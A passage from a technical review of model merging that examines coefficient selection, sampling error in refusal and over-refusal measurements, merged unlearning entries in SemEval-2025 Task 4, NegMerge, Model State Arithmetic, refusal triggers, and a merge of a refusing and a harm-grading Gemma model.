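The fitted curve made the choice less sensitive to the particular test questions, at least for Gemma. Jeong and colleagues repeated the selection on 1,000 resamples of the questions. SLIM chose the same three parents every time, whereas taking the best of the 36 measured models switched between two different pairs in 41% of the resamples. For Llama, SLIM made small changes more often than the simpler method and large changes less often.

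### A selection that ignored over-refusal

SLIM chose its coefficients by the average of the five scores. Its safety score was the share of 320 harmful HarmBench prompts that a model refused, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. In an appendix, Jeong and colleagues therefore ran the final models of all eleven methods compared on 940 benign prompts from another safety test set, WildGuardTest. SLIM's Gemma merge refused 5.6% of them, and its Llama merge refused 16.3%, the highest rate of any method on that model. The table shows four of the Llama results. The balanced score is the average of the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of benign prompts not refused.

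| Method | Evaluations | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 36 | 75.6% | 16.3% | 79.6 |
| Best of SLIM's 36 measured models | 36 | 67.3% | 13.2% | 77.0 |
| Bayesian optimization | 36 | 48.4% | 5.0% | 71.7 |
| Evolutionary search | 200 | 52.6% | 3.3% | 74.6 |

When Jeong and colleagues replaced the safety score with the balanced score, SLIM's overall rank on Llama, averaged over all five skills, fell only from first to second. It kept its rank among the methods that used 36 evaluations. However, a 10% ceiling on over-refusal would exclude the first two models in the table, and the evolutionary merge would be the best of the remaining two. Jeong and colleagues also rescored the models after the coefficients had been selected, so we can't tell which coefficients SLIM would have chosen if the benign prompts had counted during selection.

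The choice of mixture also depended heavily on the weight given to safety in the average. On Llama, SLIM's chosen mixture was 70% instruction-following model and 30% safety model. When Jeong and colleagues halved the weight of safety, the best mixture according to the fitted quadratic left out the safety model entirely. A developer who uses a weighted average must therefore guess which weights will produce acceptable rates, while one who uses a ceiling can set the acceptable rate directly.

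### Guided search and random search

Bayesian optimization chooses evaluations one at a time. After each one, it updates a statistical model that predicts scores from the coefficients and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, then uses that model to pick the next merge. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) applies a version that searches for a whole Pareto front. At each step, the method tests the merge expected to add the most hypervolume, the same measure of a front that Xie and colleagues used.

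The first setting merged an instruction-following model with a mathematics model, and the second added a coding model. Both settings used versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both searches used 30% of the benchmark questions, and the final scores came from the other 70%. These are six of the twelve comparisons, each averaged over ten runs. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a row.

| Models merged | Merge rule | Coefficients | Guided search | Random search |
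|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two | Linear | 1 | 0.0659 | 0.0664 |
| Llama, two | Linear | 1 | 0.1036 | 0.1017 |
| Qwen, two | TIES | 4 | 0.0847 | 0.0739 |
| Llama, two | TIES | 4 | 0.1145 | 0.0764 |
| Llama, two | Linear, four blocks of layers | 4 | 0.1057 | 0.0879 |
| Llama, three | Linear, four blocks of layers | 8 | 0.0634 | 0.0289 |

Guided search did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was the linear merge of two Qwen models, and the difference was also small for the linear merge of two Llama models. Small differences are unsurprising here, since 100 random values of α already cover the range from 0 to 1 closely. We can't tell from this result which method is better with only five evaluations. The guided runs also had a slight advantage, because they made 100 guided choices in addition to 4 to 18 starting points, while the random runs had only 100 evaluations.

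A developer merging two opposed parents with a single α therefore has little need for Bayesian optimization. Three measurements and one or two checks near the predicted optimum, or a plain grid of ten values, should be enough. Guided search becomes useful if no single α meets both ceilings and the developer turns to separate coefficients for different layers. In *AP-BMM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) merged a reasoning model with a cheaper instruction-tuned one by searching for one coefficient per layer. They reached trade-offs between ability and answer length that methods with a single global coefficient missed even with twice as many evaluations.

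### Sampling error

Every measured rate depends partly on which prompts happen to be in the test. If a model refuses a fraction p of harmless requests and the developer tests n independent ones, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a 5% over-refusal rate measured on 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/500) = 0.0097, or about one percentage point. Halving it takes four times as many prompts.

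An error of one percentage point in the midpoint's over-refusal rate is enough to overturn the result of the invented example. If the true rate were 6.5% instead of the measured 5.5%, the quadratic would not fall to 5% until α = 0.60, where harmful compliance is already 2.5%. No coefficient would then meet both ceilings, although some appeared to with the measured rate.

The true uncertainty is often larger than the formula gives. Twenty paraphrases of one request provide less information than twenty unrelated requests, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes a standard error formula for such clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of one point would correspond to a true one of between 1.7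 and 2.5 points.

Judges make mistakes too, and testing more prompts does not average them out. If an AI judge catches 90% of refusals but also mistakes 2% of ordinary answers for refusals, a true refusal rate of 5% will be measured as 6.4%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's true failure rate exceeds a threshold, which accounts for judge errors by adjusting the threshold applied to the measured rate.

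Comparing two merges is easier than comparing one merge with a ceiling. If both answer the same prompts, much of the luck in the choice of prompts cancels in the difference, which is why *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons. Suppose one merge refuses 30 of 500 harmless prompts and another refuses 22 of those 30 and no others. The difference is 1.6 points. Its standard error is 0.56 points if the developer compares the answers prompt by prompt, but 1.4 points if the two rates are treated as separate measurements. Pairing can therefore show that the second merge refuses less, but it does not make the estimate of either merge's own rate more precise.

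### Why the chosen merge needs fresh prompts

Luck can make the best of 625 layer-wise merges look better than it is, and it can do the same in a search over a few values of α. Suppose five merges each have a true over-refusal rate of 5.5%, just above the ceiling. With 500 prompts, each has about a 36% chance of measuring 5% or less. If their measurement errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 89%. Using the same prompts for all five makes their errors similar and lowers this figure, but the developer would still be selecting partly for luck. Farzaneh and Simeone show this effect with a simple classifier. When a grid search picked the setting with the lowest measured error, the true error exceeded the tolerated level much more often than under a method that accounts for the uncertainty.

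The usual remedy is to split the prompts into two sets. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) uses one set to find and rank the most promising settings, and the other to test whether they satisfy the limits. A developer with a single α can simply choose its value on the first set and test only that merge on the second. If the merge fails and the developer tests another on the same prompts, those prompts are no longer fresh.

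To pass such a test, a merge needs measured rates below the targets. Suppose the developer accepts at most a 5% chance of approving a merge whose true over-refusal rate is above 5%. The merge may then refuse no more than 16 of 500 fresh harmless prompts, or 3.2%. By the same standard, the 2% ceiling on harmful compliance allows it to answer no more than 4 of 500 dangerous prompts, or 0.8%. The merge at α = 0.55, with predicted rates of 4.7% and 2.0%, would almost certainly fail. A larger test would help only a little. Even with 5,000 harmless prompts, the merge could refuse no more than about 4.5% of them. The developer would need parents whose merges fall further below the chord, or a looser target.

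A coefficient that hits the target on fresh prompts from the same source can still miss it in actual use, where prompts may differ from those in the test. SLIM's Gemma merge refused 84% of the HarmBench prompts that had guided its selection but only 59% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardTest, though some of that gap may be because WildGuardTest is harder. In the 2025 unlearning competition, a fixed merge recipe that worked on one dataset missed on private data.

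## Too forgetful and too retentive: merging unlearned models

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Developers may need it when someone asks them to delete personal data, or when a model recites copyrighted text. Retraining without the data is sure to work, but it usually costs too much for a large language model. Cheaper methods fine-tune the existing model until it stops reproducing the data, but they often over-forget, also removing things the model should have kept, or under-forget, leaving some of what it should have lost.

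ZJUKLAB, a team from Zhejiang University, merged a model that forgot too much with one that retained too much for SemEval-2025 Task 4, a public unlearning competition. Their entry is the clearest test so far of merging oppositely biased checkpoints, partly because the organizers reran it on documents the team had never seen.

### The competition and its score

Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) organized the competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*. They fine-tuned two sizes of OLMo, an open language model, until both had memorized 1,387 short documents: invented stories, invented biographies with made-up phone numbers and addresses, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Entrants had to remove 697 of the documents (the forget set) from the model while keeping the other 690 (the retain set).

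An entry's total score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

1. The task aggregate combines twelve tests of memorization. For each kind of document in each set, the model completes passages and answers questions. A close match with the original raises the score on the retain set and lowers it on the forget set. The aggregate is the harmonic mean of the twelve scores, so one very low score pulls it down sharply.
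2. The membership score measures whether the model still gives away which documents it trained on.
3. The last number is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The organizers disqualified 7-billion-parameter models that scored below 0.371, three-quarters of the accuracy before unlearning.

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a text was in a model's training data from how well the model predicts it. The organizers compared forgotten Wikipedia biographies with similar ones that the model had never seen. The result is an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten biography looks more familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unseen one. The membership score is

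1 − 2|AUC − 0.5|

At an AUC of 0.5, the attacker can only guess, and the score is 1. An AUC near 1 means the model still recognizes the texts it was meant to forget. Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, interpret an AUC near 0 as over-forgetting. Unlearning has then made those texts less likely under the model than texts it has never seen, so an attacker could still pick them out. AUCs of 0.98 and 0.02 both give a score of 0.04, so the score alone does not show whether a model has forgotten too little or too much.

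The organizers also ran several standard unlearning methods as baselines, with the same learning rate and number of passes for both model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model forgot too much and the 1-billion-parameter model too little, so a developer can't assume that settings tuned on one model will suit another.

### One objective, two settings

ZJUKLAB trained both parents on the same objective, a weighted sum of three losses:

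L = w₁ L_forget + w₂ L_retain + w₃ L_KL

The second term is ordinary training on the retain set, and the third penalizes predictions on the retain set that drift from a reference. The first comes from a method called negative preference optimization. If p is the probability that the model gives to a forget-set text and p₀ is the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it, then

L_forget = −(2/b) × average of log σ(−b log(p/p₀)),

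where σ is the sigmoid function and b is a constant. As p falls far below p₀, this loss approaches zero and the pressure to forget fades. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, raises the ordinary loss on the forget set without any such limit and can wreck the model.

The appendix to *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* lists the settings of both parents. Only these differed:

| Setting | Over-forgetting parent | Under-forgetting parent |
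|---|---|---|
| Weight on forgetting | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weight on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weight on staying close to the reference | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Examples per batch | 1 | 2 |

Both parents trained for five passes over the data, but the over-forgetting parent used smaller batches, so it received about twice as many weight updates. Its loss also put less weight on staying close to the reference. Because the team changed the loss weights and the batch size together, we can't tell which caused the difference in forgetting.

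Each run produced an adapter, a saved set of LoRA weight changes. The team merged the two adapters with TIES, which trims small changes and keeps only those that agree with the dominant sign. On the organizers' public data, the three models scored as follows:

| Model | AUC | Membership score | Task aggregate | MMLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-forgetting parent | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.968 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
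| Under-forgetting parent | 0.818 | 0.364 | 0.659 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| TIES merge | 0.501 | 0.997 | 0.939 | 0.480 | 0.806 |

### Where the gain came from

The merged model's total is 0.325 higher than the over-forgetting parent's. Nearly all of this gain comes from the membership score, which contributes (0.997 − 0.045)/3 = 0.317. MMLU adds 0.016, and the task aggregate subtracts 0.010.

The membership score peaks between the parents because it is highest at an AUC of 0.5, and one parent's AUC is above 0.5 while the other's is below. By the continuity argument, some linear interpolation between them would have an AUC of 0.5 and therefore a membership score of 1, even if the model were poor in every other respect. A total score well above both parents' is therefore weak evidence that merging improved the trade-off.

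A more informative comparison is between the merge and the point with the same AUC on a straight line between the parents' results. The AUC on that line reaches 0.5 about 60% of the way from the over-forgetting parent to the under-forgetting one, where the task aggregate would be 0.78 and MMLU 0.467, for a total of 0.75. The merge scored 0.939 and 0.480. It moved most of the way toward the under-forgetting parent on membership while losing little of the over-forgetting parent's task aggregate. This is the experiment's best evidence that the merge did something useful. The comparison is rough because the task aggregate is a harmonic mean of twelve scores, which does not change linearly even when the scores do.

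A single run with intermediate settings, most obviously loss weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, might have done just as well. The paper justifies merging by claiming that finding settings that balance all the measures is difficult and "sometimes even impossible", but it reports only the two parents, with no sweep or intermediate run.

The training curves suggest that stopping the first run early would not have been an easy alternative. For most of the first pass over the data, its scores on the forget and retain sets fell together. They began to recover only after about 165 steps, when the weights also started moving at 70 to 85 degrees to their earlier direction. An early checkpoint would probably have forgotten some of both sets instead of being a gentler version of the final model.

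### Why did linear averaging fail?

The team compared five merge rules on the same two adapters:

| Merge rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.244 |
| DARE, then linear | 0.440 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.558 |
| DARE, then TIES | 0.561 |
| TIES | 0.806 |

The linear merge scored far below both parents. This is surprising because both parents had unlearned the same documents, and linear averaging keeps shared changes.

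Judging by its total score, the linear merge may have recovered much of what its parents had forgotten. If its MMLU accuracy was between theirs, its task aggregate and membership score added up to only 0.24 to 0.30. A model that had forgotten nothing would get close to zero on those two measures and keep an MMLU accuracy of about 0.49, so it would score about 0.16 in total.

The cause may be that the team averaged the two thin matrices of each adapter separately, which can erase shared changes. This is a guess, because the paper does not specify how the linear merge combined the adapters. Until someone repeats the comparison with full weight changes, the result is stronger evidence of a problem with merging adapters than of a problem with linear averaging.

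The team also tuned the fraction of changes that TIES keeps, trying 60%, 80% and 100% instead of the usual 20%. According to their analysis, keeping 60% left the merged model too forgetful and keeping everything left it too retentive, so they chose 80%. The fraction worked much like an interpolation coefficient. But the team picked both the merging rule and the fraction on the same public data they used for the final score. The AUC of 0.501 is therefore partly the result of selecting the best of at least seven merged models.

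### The blind evaluation

For the official ranking, entrants submitted code instead of finished models. The organizers ran the code on private forget and retain sets and scored the resulting models. The table gives the top three 7-billion-parameter entries and two of the baselines.

| Entry | Task aggregate | Membership score | MMLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
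| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 |

ZJUKLAB came second. Its task aggregate and MMLU accuracy were almost the same as on the public data, but its membership score fell from 0.997 to 0.048, erasing the merge's entire benefit on that measure. The total of 0.487 is about what each parent had scored on the public data. The team suggests that differences between the two datasets may be responsible.

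A membership score of 0.048 corresponds to an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024, and the published results do not show which. Ramakrishna and colleagues take the score as a sign that the model had not completely removed the information, which implies the higher value. The lower value would mean that the merged model had over-forgotten it.

That second reading is an inference, but several results support it. The blind scores resemble those of the over-forgetting parent on the public data, where it had a membership score of 0.045 and a task aggregate of 0.968. The under-forgetting parent's task aggregate was only 0.659. The merged model's completions of forgotten texts were also less like the originals than one would expect from a model that had never seen them. Premptis and colleagues trained the original OLMo on the public retain set alone, as a stand-in for perfect unlearning. Its completions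 of the forgotten invented biographies had an overlap of 0.59 with the originals, because all these biographies follow the same pattern. The overlap for ZJUKLAB's merged model on the private biographies was at most 0.02.

The organizers' breakdown of the twelve tests seems to offer further support, since it lists retain-set scores as low as 0.527 for ZJUKLAB. But it appears to have switched the rows of ZJUKLAB and YNU. The twelve scores listed for ZJUKLAB have a harmonic mean of 0.834, which is YNU's task aggregate, and those listed for YNU have a harmonic mean of 0.944, which is ZJUKLAB's. If the rows are switched, ZJUKLAB's retain-set scores ranged from 0.749 to 0.984, and there was no severe loss of retained documents. (The overlap of at most 0.02 holds for either row.)

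Some evidence also supports the organizers' reading. In one of AILS-NTUA's experiments, models with an average task aggregate of 0.828 still had an AUC of about 0.94, so a model can pass the memorization tests and still retain detectable traces of the texts. ZJUKLAB's blind MMLU accuracy of 0.471 was also closer to the under-forgetting parent's. On balance, over-forgetting looks somewhat more likely, but the raw AUC would settle the question.

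Either way, a merge recipe that balanced two parents on one dataset did not balance the parents that the same code produced on another. Retraining on new documents changes both parents, and therefore the right mixture. The submitted recipe had no step for adjusting the merge to the new data. A developer who could measure the AUC on that data might have restored the balance with such a step, provided that the new parents still fell on opposite sides of 0.5.

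### A single run that reached the target

AILS-NTUA, a team from the National Technical University of Athens, won without merging. Their method raises the loss on forget-set examples while lowering it on retain-set examples. It processes the forget set in chunks of 32 examples and adds seven retain-set examples for each forget-set example.

The number of passes over each chunk had a strong effect on the membership score. These results on the public training data are averages over three random seeds:

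| Passes per chunk | Membership score | Task aggregate | MMLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.828 | 0.453 | 0.467 |
| 5 | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.413 | 0.721 |
| 7 | 0.585 | 0.944 | 0.430 | 0.653 |

The AUC was about 0.94 after four passes and 0.29 after seven. The four-pass model thus forgot too little and the seven-pass model too much, much like ZJUKLAB's parent models, and a five-pass run landed between them. Applying the adapter to more of the network raised the five-pass total to 0.751. So for this method, at least, a single run could come close to the membership target, and that run could be found by trying different numbers of passes.

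The setting also worked on new data. In the blind evaluation, AILS-NTUA's membership score was 0.847, moderately below the 0.88 to 0.95 range on the public data.

The two teams used different training objectives, so these results do not prove that searching is better than merging. ZJUKLAB's merge had a higher total on the public data (0.806), with a better task aggregate and MMLU accuracy. It also seems to have needed less training. ZJUKLAB reports two runs, while AILS-NTUA's main comparison alone covered eleven configurations with three seeds each, after a broader search on a smaller dataset. A direct test of merging against searching would be to merge AILS-NTUA's four-pass and seven-pass models and compare the result with the five-pass one, but nobody has done this.

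### What the scores missed

ZJUKLAB's merged model had a serious fault that barely affected its total score. When asked for the email address of a person in the forget set, it replied "6 6 6", and it gave the same reply when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The team wrote 50 common-knowledge questions in the style of those in the forget set, and accuracy on them fell from 0.88 before unlearning to 0.35 afterward.

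This was hard to predict from the MMLU accuracy of 0.480, because MMLU is multiple-choice and a model can do well on it while failing to write out a simple fact. The team blames the training process, which repeatedly penalizes the original answers without providing good replacements. Repeating a digit is an easy way to lower that loss, particularly when many of the answers to be forgotten are phone numbers and dates.

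Merging is poorly suited to fixing such a fault because it tends to preserve changes that both parents share. The parents had the same objective, so they would likely have learned the same shortcut. The paper does not give either parent's accuracy on the 50 questions, so we can't tell whether merging made the problem better or worse.

AILS-NTUA's winning model had a similar problem, often breaking off into "10 10 10", even on ordinary questions. Premptis and colleagues largely fixed it by using a single example per training update. The resulting model wrote coherent text in nearly all the cases where the submitted one had failed, and its MMLU accuracy was 0.519, up from 0.495 before unlearning. But its AUC was 0.337, which gave it a membership score of only 0.674. Its total under the competition's formula would be about 0.69, lower than the total for the configuration with the broken outputs.

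The competition's ideal values are also questionable. The model that Premptis and colleagues trained on the retain set alone had an AUC of 0.449, for a membership score of 0.898, and a task aggregate of 0.844. ZJUKLAB measured an AUC of 0.46 for the original OLMo, before the organizers made it memorize the documents. The forgotten and unseen biographies apparently differ slightly for reasons unrelated to memorization. ZJUKLAB's merge outscored the retain-only model, the stand-in for perfect unlearning, on both measures, so part of its gain came from going beyond the real goal. A developer using membership inference as a behavioral target should first measure the AUC of a model that has never seen the data, if one is available, and aim for that value.

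The membership score can mean little on its own. The gradient-ascent baseline scored 0.912 despite a task aggregate of zero, because a ruined model assigns about equally low probability to forgotten and unseen texts.

### Merging a whole sweep

A developer can merge all the models that a hyperparameter search for unlearning produces. Kim, Han and Choe (2025) did this with image classifiers in *NegMerge*. They started from Ilharco and colleagues' method, which fine-tunes a model on the data to be forgotten and then subtracts the resulting task vector. Depending on the fine-tuning settings, accuracy on that data varied by up to 15 percentage points.

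Instead of selecting the best run, NegMerge uses all of them:

1. Fine-tune the model on the forget set with each of, say, 30 settings, and compute the task vectors.
2. Keep a weight's change only if it has the same sign in all 30 vectors, and set it to zero otherwise.
3. Average what remains, multiply it by a scaling factor and subtract it from the original model.

Step 2 usually removes 90% to 95% of the changes. Kim and colleagues assume that changes on which all the runs agree come from the forget set, and that the others come from the particular settings.

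They tested the method on CLIP, with eight datasets to forget in turn and ImageNet as the test of retained ability. They allowed accuracy on ImageNet to fall by at most 5% of its original value on validation data, so the methods differ mainly in how much they forget. These are average accuracies for the smallest model:

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten data (lower is better) | Accuracy on ImageNet |
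|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.13% | 63.33% |
| Best single run | 23.63% | 60.60% |
| Average of all runs | 22.50% | 60.55% |
| Greedy soup | 23.31% | 60.75% |
| TIES | 26.21% | 61.08% |
| NegMerge | 20.76% | 60.36% |

NegMerge forgot 2.9 points more than the best single run but scored 0.24 points lower on ImageNet. On the two larger CLIP models, it forgot 1.4 and 1.9 points more without a meaningful loss on ImageNet. Unlike ZJUKLAB's experiment, this one compares merging with a search that uses the same training runs. Merging also needed fewer evaluations, because choosing among 20 scaling factors takes 600 evaluations for 30 separate models but only 20 for one merged vector.

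The gain depends on having enough runs, though. On a dataset of car models, merging 30 runs with NegMerge left an accuracy of 27.4%, compared with 29.0% for the best single run. Merging ten runs did slightly better (26.6%), but merging five left 30.5%, worse than the best run of the full sweep.

TIES did worse than the best single run here, although it was by far the best rule in ZJUKLAB's comparison. This may be because Kim and colleagues merged many attempts at the same goal. When those runs disagreed on the sign of a change, the disagreement was probably noise, but TIES still keeps the majority side. The shared goal also makes NegMerge closer to a soup than to a merge of opposed parents. With only two parents, NegMerge would delete every opposed change, such as +0.9 in one and −0.5 in the other, and average those that agree. That might suit a pair that forgets the same data to different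 degrees, but Kim and colleagues did not test such a pair, or any language model.

### Using a checkpoint from before the data

Both approaches so far begin with a model that already contains the unwanted data. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, instead use an older checkpoint that the developer saved before the model saw the data. They call the method Model State Arithmetic. It fine-tunes the old checkpoint C on the forget set and takes the resulting change, v_f, as an estimate of what the data did to the final model. If a retain set is available, a second change, v_r, comes from fine-tuning C on a sample of it. The unlearned model is

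θ_final − a v_f + b v_r,

where the developer chooses a and b. Ordinary task-vector subtraction, which Bel-Enguix and Gómez-Adorno (2025) were among those to try in the SemEval competition, computes v_f from the final model. Rezaei and colleagues argue that this gives a noisier estimate, because the final model has already learned the data.

One of their tests used MUSE-Books, in which a model trains on 29 books and then has to forget four. The second column below is the AUC of a membership attack on the forgotten books. The attack had an AUC of 0.45 on the model trained without those books, so that is the target.

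| Model | Membership AUC | Knowledge of retained books |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Trained without the four books | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Model State Arithmetic, latest clean checkpoint | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Model State Arithmetic, much older checkpoint | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Gradient difference | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| RMU | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Task-vector subtraction | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Negative preference optimization | 1.00 | 0.62 |

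Gradient difference, which AILS-NTUA built its system on, came closest to the target AUC but lost about a third of the knowledge the model should have kept. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the forgotten data, did well on both measures, as did Model State Arithmetic with a recent checkpoint. Using a much older checkpoint, from about 3.5 trillion training tokens earlier, led to clear over-forgetting.

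Model State Arithmetic had a larger advantage over ordinary task-vector subtraction in a test of whether the model returned to its earlier state. Rezaei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on false statements about well-known people and places, which cut its accuracy on questions about them from 64.8% to 44.3%. Model State Arithmetic restored accuracy to 64.0%, while task-vector subtraction reached only 44.5%.

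RMU was better on some measures. In a test with facts about invented authors, 92% of an RMU model's answers avoided the fact it was meant to forget, compared with 84% for Model State Arithmetic. But because the RMU model often refused to answer, only 8% of its answers resembled those of a model that had never been trained on those authors, compared with 42% for Model State Arithmetic. Rezaei and colleagues point out that such a refusal could reveal that someone had asked for the information to be deleted.

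With this method, a developer who has kept a suitable checkpoint has one less reason to train opposed parents, because changing a and b adjusts how much the model forgets without another training run. Both values still need tuning, and the method can overshoot, as the results above show. On MUSE-Books it forgot too much, while RMU forgot slightly too little. Both methods started from the same model, so the resulting models could serve as opposed parents, but Rezaei and colleagues did not try merging them.

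## Too cautious and too permissive: merging for refusal behavior

In the unlearning competition, everyone knew which documents a model had to forget. Nobody can list in advance all the requests a deployed model will have to accept or refuse, so developers estimate its caution from test prompts. The estimate depends heavily on which prompts they choose.

### The choice of test prompts

Nearly every model answers a plainly innocent question, so the designers of over-refusal tests write harmless requests that look dangerous. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, published over-refusal rates range from 3% to 75%:

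| Test set | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| BOLD | 2.8% |
| XSTest | 4.2% |
| OR-Bench | 11.1% |
| PHTest | 17.7% |
| FalseReject | 47.4% |
| OR-Bench-1K | 74.7% |

The first three rates come from Al Hasan and Biswas, and the others come from *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025). The two papers may have scored refusals differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide range. A 5% ceiling would be easy to meet on BOLD, which consists of ordinary prompts about people and groups, but practically impossible on OR-Bench-1K, a selection of hard prompts from OR-Bench.

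How much over-refusal rises with extra caution also depends on the test. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes a model's outputs with those of a safer model. As the safer model's share grew, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 38% to 91% and then leveled off. Over-refusal rose from 6.7% to 24.4% on XSTest, but only from about 15% to 20% on OR-Bench's hard prompts. A developer choosing a merging coefficient could face the same problem, since the increase in over-refusal could look small on one test and large on another.

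Even within one test set, the average refusal rate can hide large differences. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the benign prompts in ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish. The Llama merge that Jeong and colleagues selected refused benign requests phrased like attacks nearly twice as often as other benign requests.

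### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues attribute this clustering to refusal triggers, which are harmless cues in harmful training requests that a model can learn to associate with refusal. Suppose the training data pairs a refusal with a request to "explain the steps" for breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office. The model should learn to refuse because of the theft, but it can learn to refuse because of the filing cabinet, the office or the phrase "explain the steps".

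To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. The filing cabinet request became a question about retrieving the documents legally and securely. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each question in three versions, each further from the original than the last. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had lost its safety training and measured how often it refused these harmless questions.

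| Harmless question | Before training | Trained on harmful requests only | 20% weight on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

In the last column, where harmless requests had 80% of the weight in training, refusals fell as the questions became less similar to the training requests. In a similar experiment with Llama 2, the harmless questions that the model refused also had internal representations closer to those of the triggers.

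A merge can therefore have the right average error rate but concentrate its errors on certain kinds of prompts. If a tenth of the harmless test prompts contain triggers, a model that refuses 41% of those and 1% of the rest has an over-refusal rate of exactly 5%. Changing α is a poor way to fix this, because it weakens refusals of harmful requests along with the triggers. It also leaves in place any triggers that the parents share, and they may share many if both were trained on the same harmful requests.

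Changing the training data works better. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples with 248 built from the triggers themselves. For Llama 3, over-refusal averaged over five test sets fell from 89.6% to 28.5%, while the success rate of harmful requests, averaged over three sets, rose from 0.5% to 4.4%. The examples had to stay close to the triggers, because versions that dropped details raised refusals on one set of everyday requests from 21% to between 55% and 60%. Even with the new examples, the model refused 59% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, compared with 17% before safety training. A developer who needs an over-corrected parent would still benefit from including such examples, so that the parent is too cautious in general and not only about requests that contain the triggers.

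### One parent that refuses and one that grades

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google chat model, that respond very differently to harmful requests. They trained the refusing parent on about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a dataset of jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training). They trained the grading parent to rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 3, using about 9,000 medical prompts from the CARES benchmark. All other training settings were the same.

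They merged the parents in equal parts using four merging rules and measured the share of correct harm grades, the share of attacks refused, and the share of benign prompts not refused. The last column is the average of the two refusal measures.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Attacks refused | Benign prompts answered | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% | 60.8 |
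| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% | 50.4 |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% | 80.9 |
| Linear | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 81.05 |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% | 80.85 |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% | 78.25 |
| DARE+TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 79.1 |

The refusing parent is over-corrected, since it refuses about a quarter of benign prompts. The linear merge answered 7.2 points more of the benign prompts than this parent and refused 6.9 points fewer of the attacks, so the average of the two rates rose by only 0.15 points. That gain is smaller than the 0.2-point difference between the linear and SLERP merges, which should be almost the same model because the parents' weights are nearly parallel.

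The linear merge looks much better when compared with the chord. A random mixture of the two parents that answered 81.0% of benign prompts would refuse only 64.0% of attacks, 17 points less than the merge. But as the threshold example showed, a model can beat the chord without judging prompts any better. If harm scores are again assumed to be normally distributed, the refusing parent's rates imply that its average scores for attacks and benign prompts are 1.81 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.76 for the linear merge. By this rough measure, the merged model was no better than the refusing parent at telling attacks from benign prompts, and differed mainly in having a higher threshold for refusal.

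The merged model almost lost the ability to grade harm. Its accuracy was 12.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four grades, so it probably often failed to give any grade.

The grading parent is also not a permissive assistant. Its 0.8% refusal rate on attacks does not mean it helped the attackers. It was trained to output harm grades, so it probably answered attacks with grades, which do not count as refusals. The merged models may also have graded some of the benign prompts they were counted as answering. The experiment therefore tests whether a merge can combine two safety skills, not whether too much caution and too little cancel out.

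### Why refusal survived and grading did not

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lengths of the task vectors. The refusing parent's vector was four to five times as long as the grading parent's in every layer (0.84 to 1.41, compared with 0.20 to 0.35). The two vectors were almost exactly perpendicular (cosine 0.011), so they did not oppose each other.

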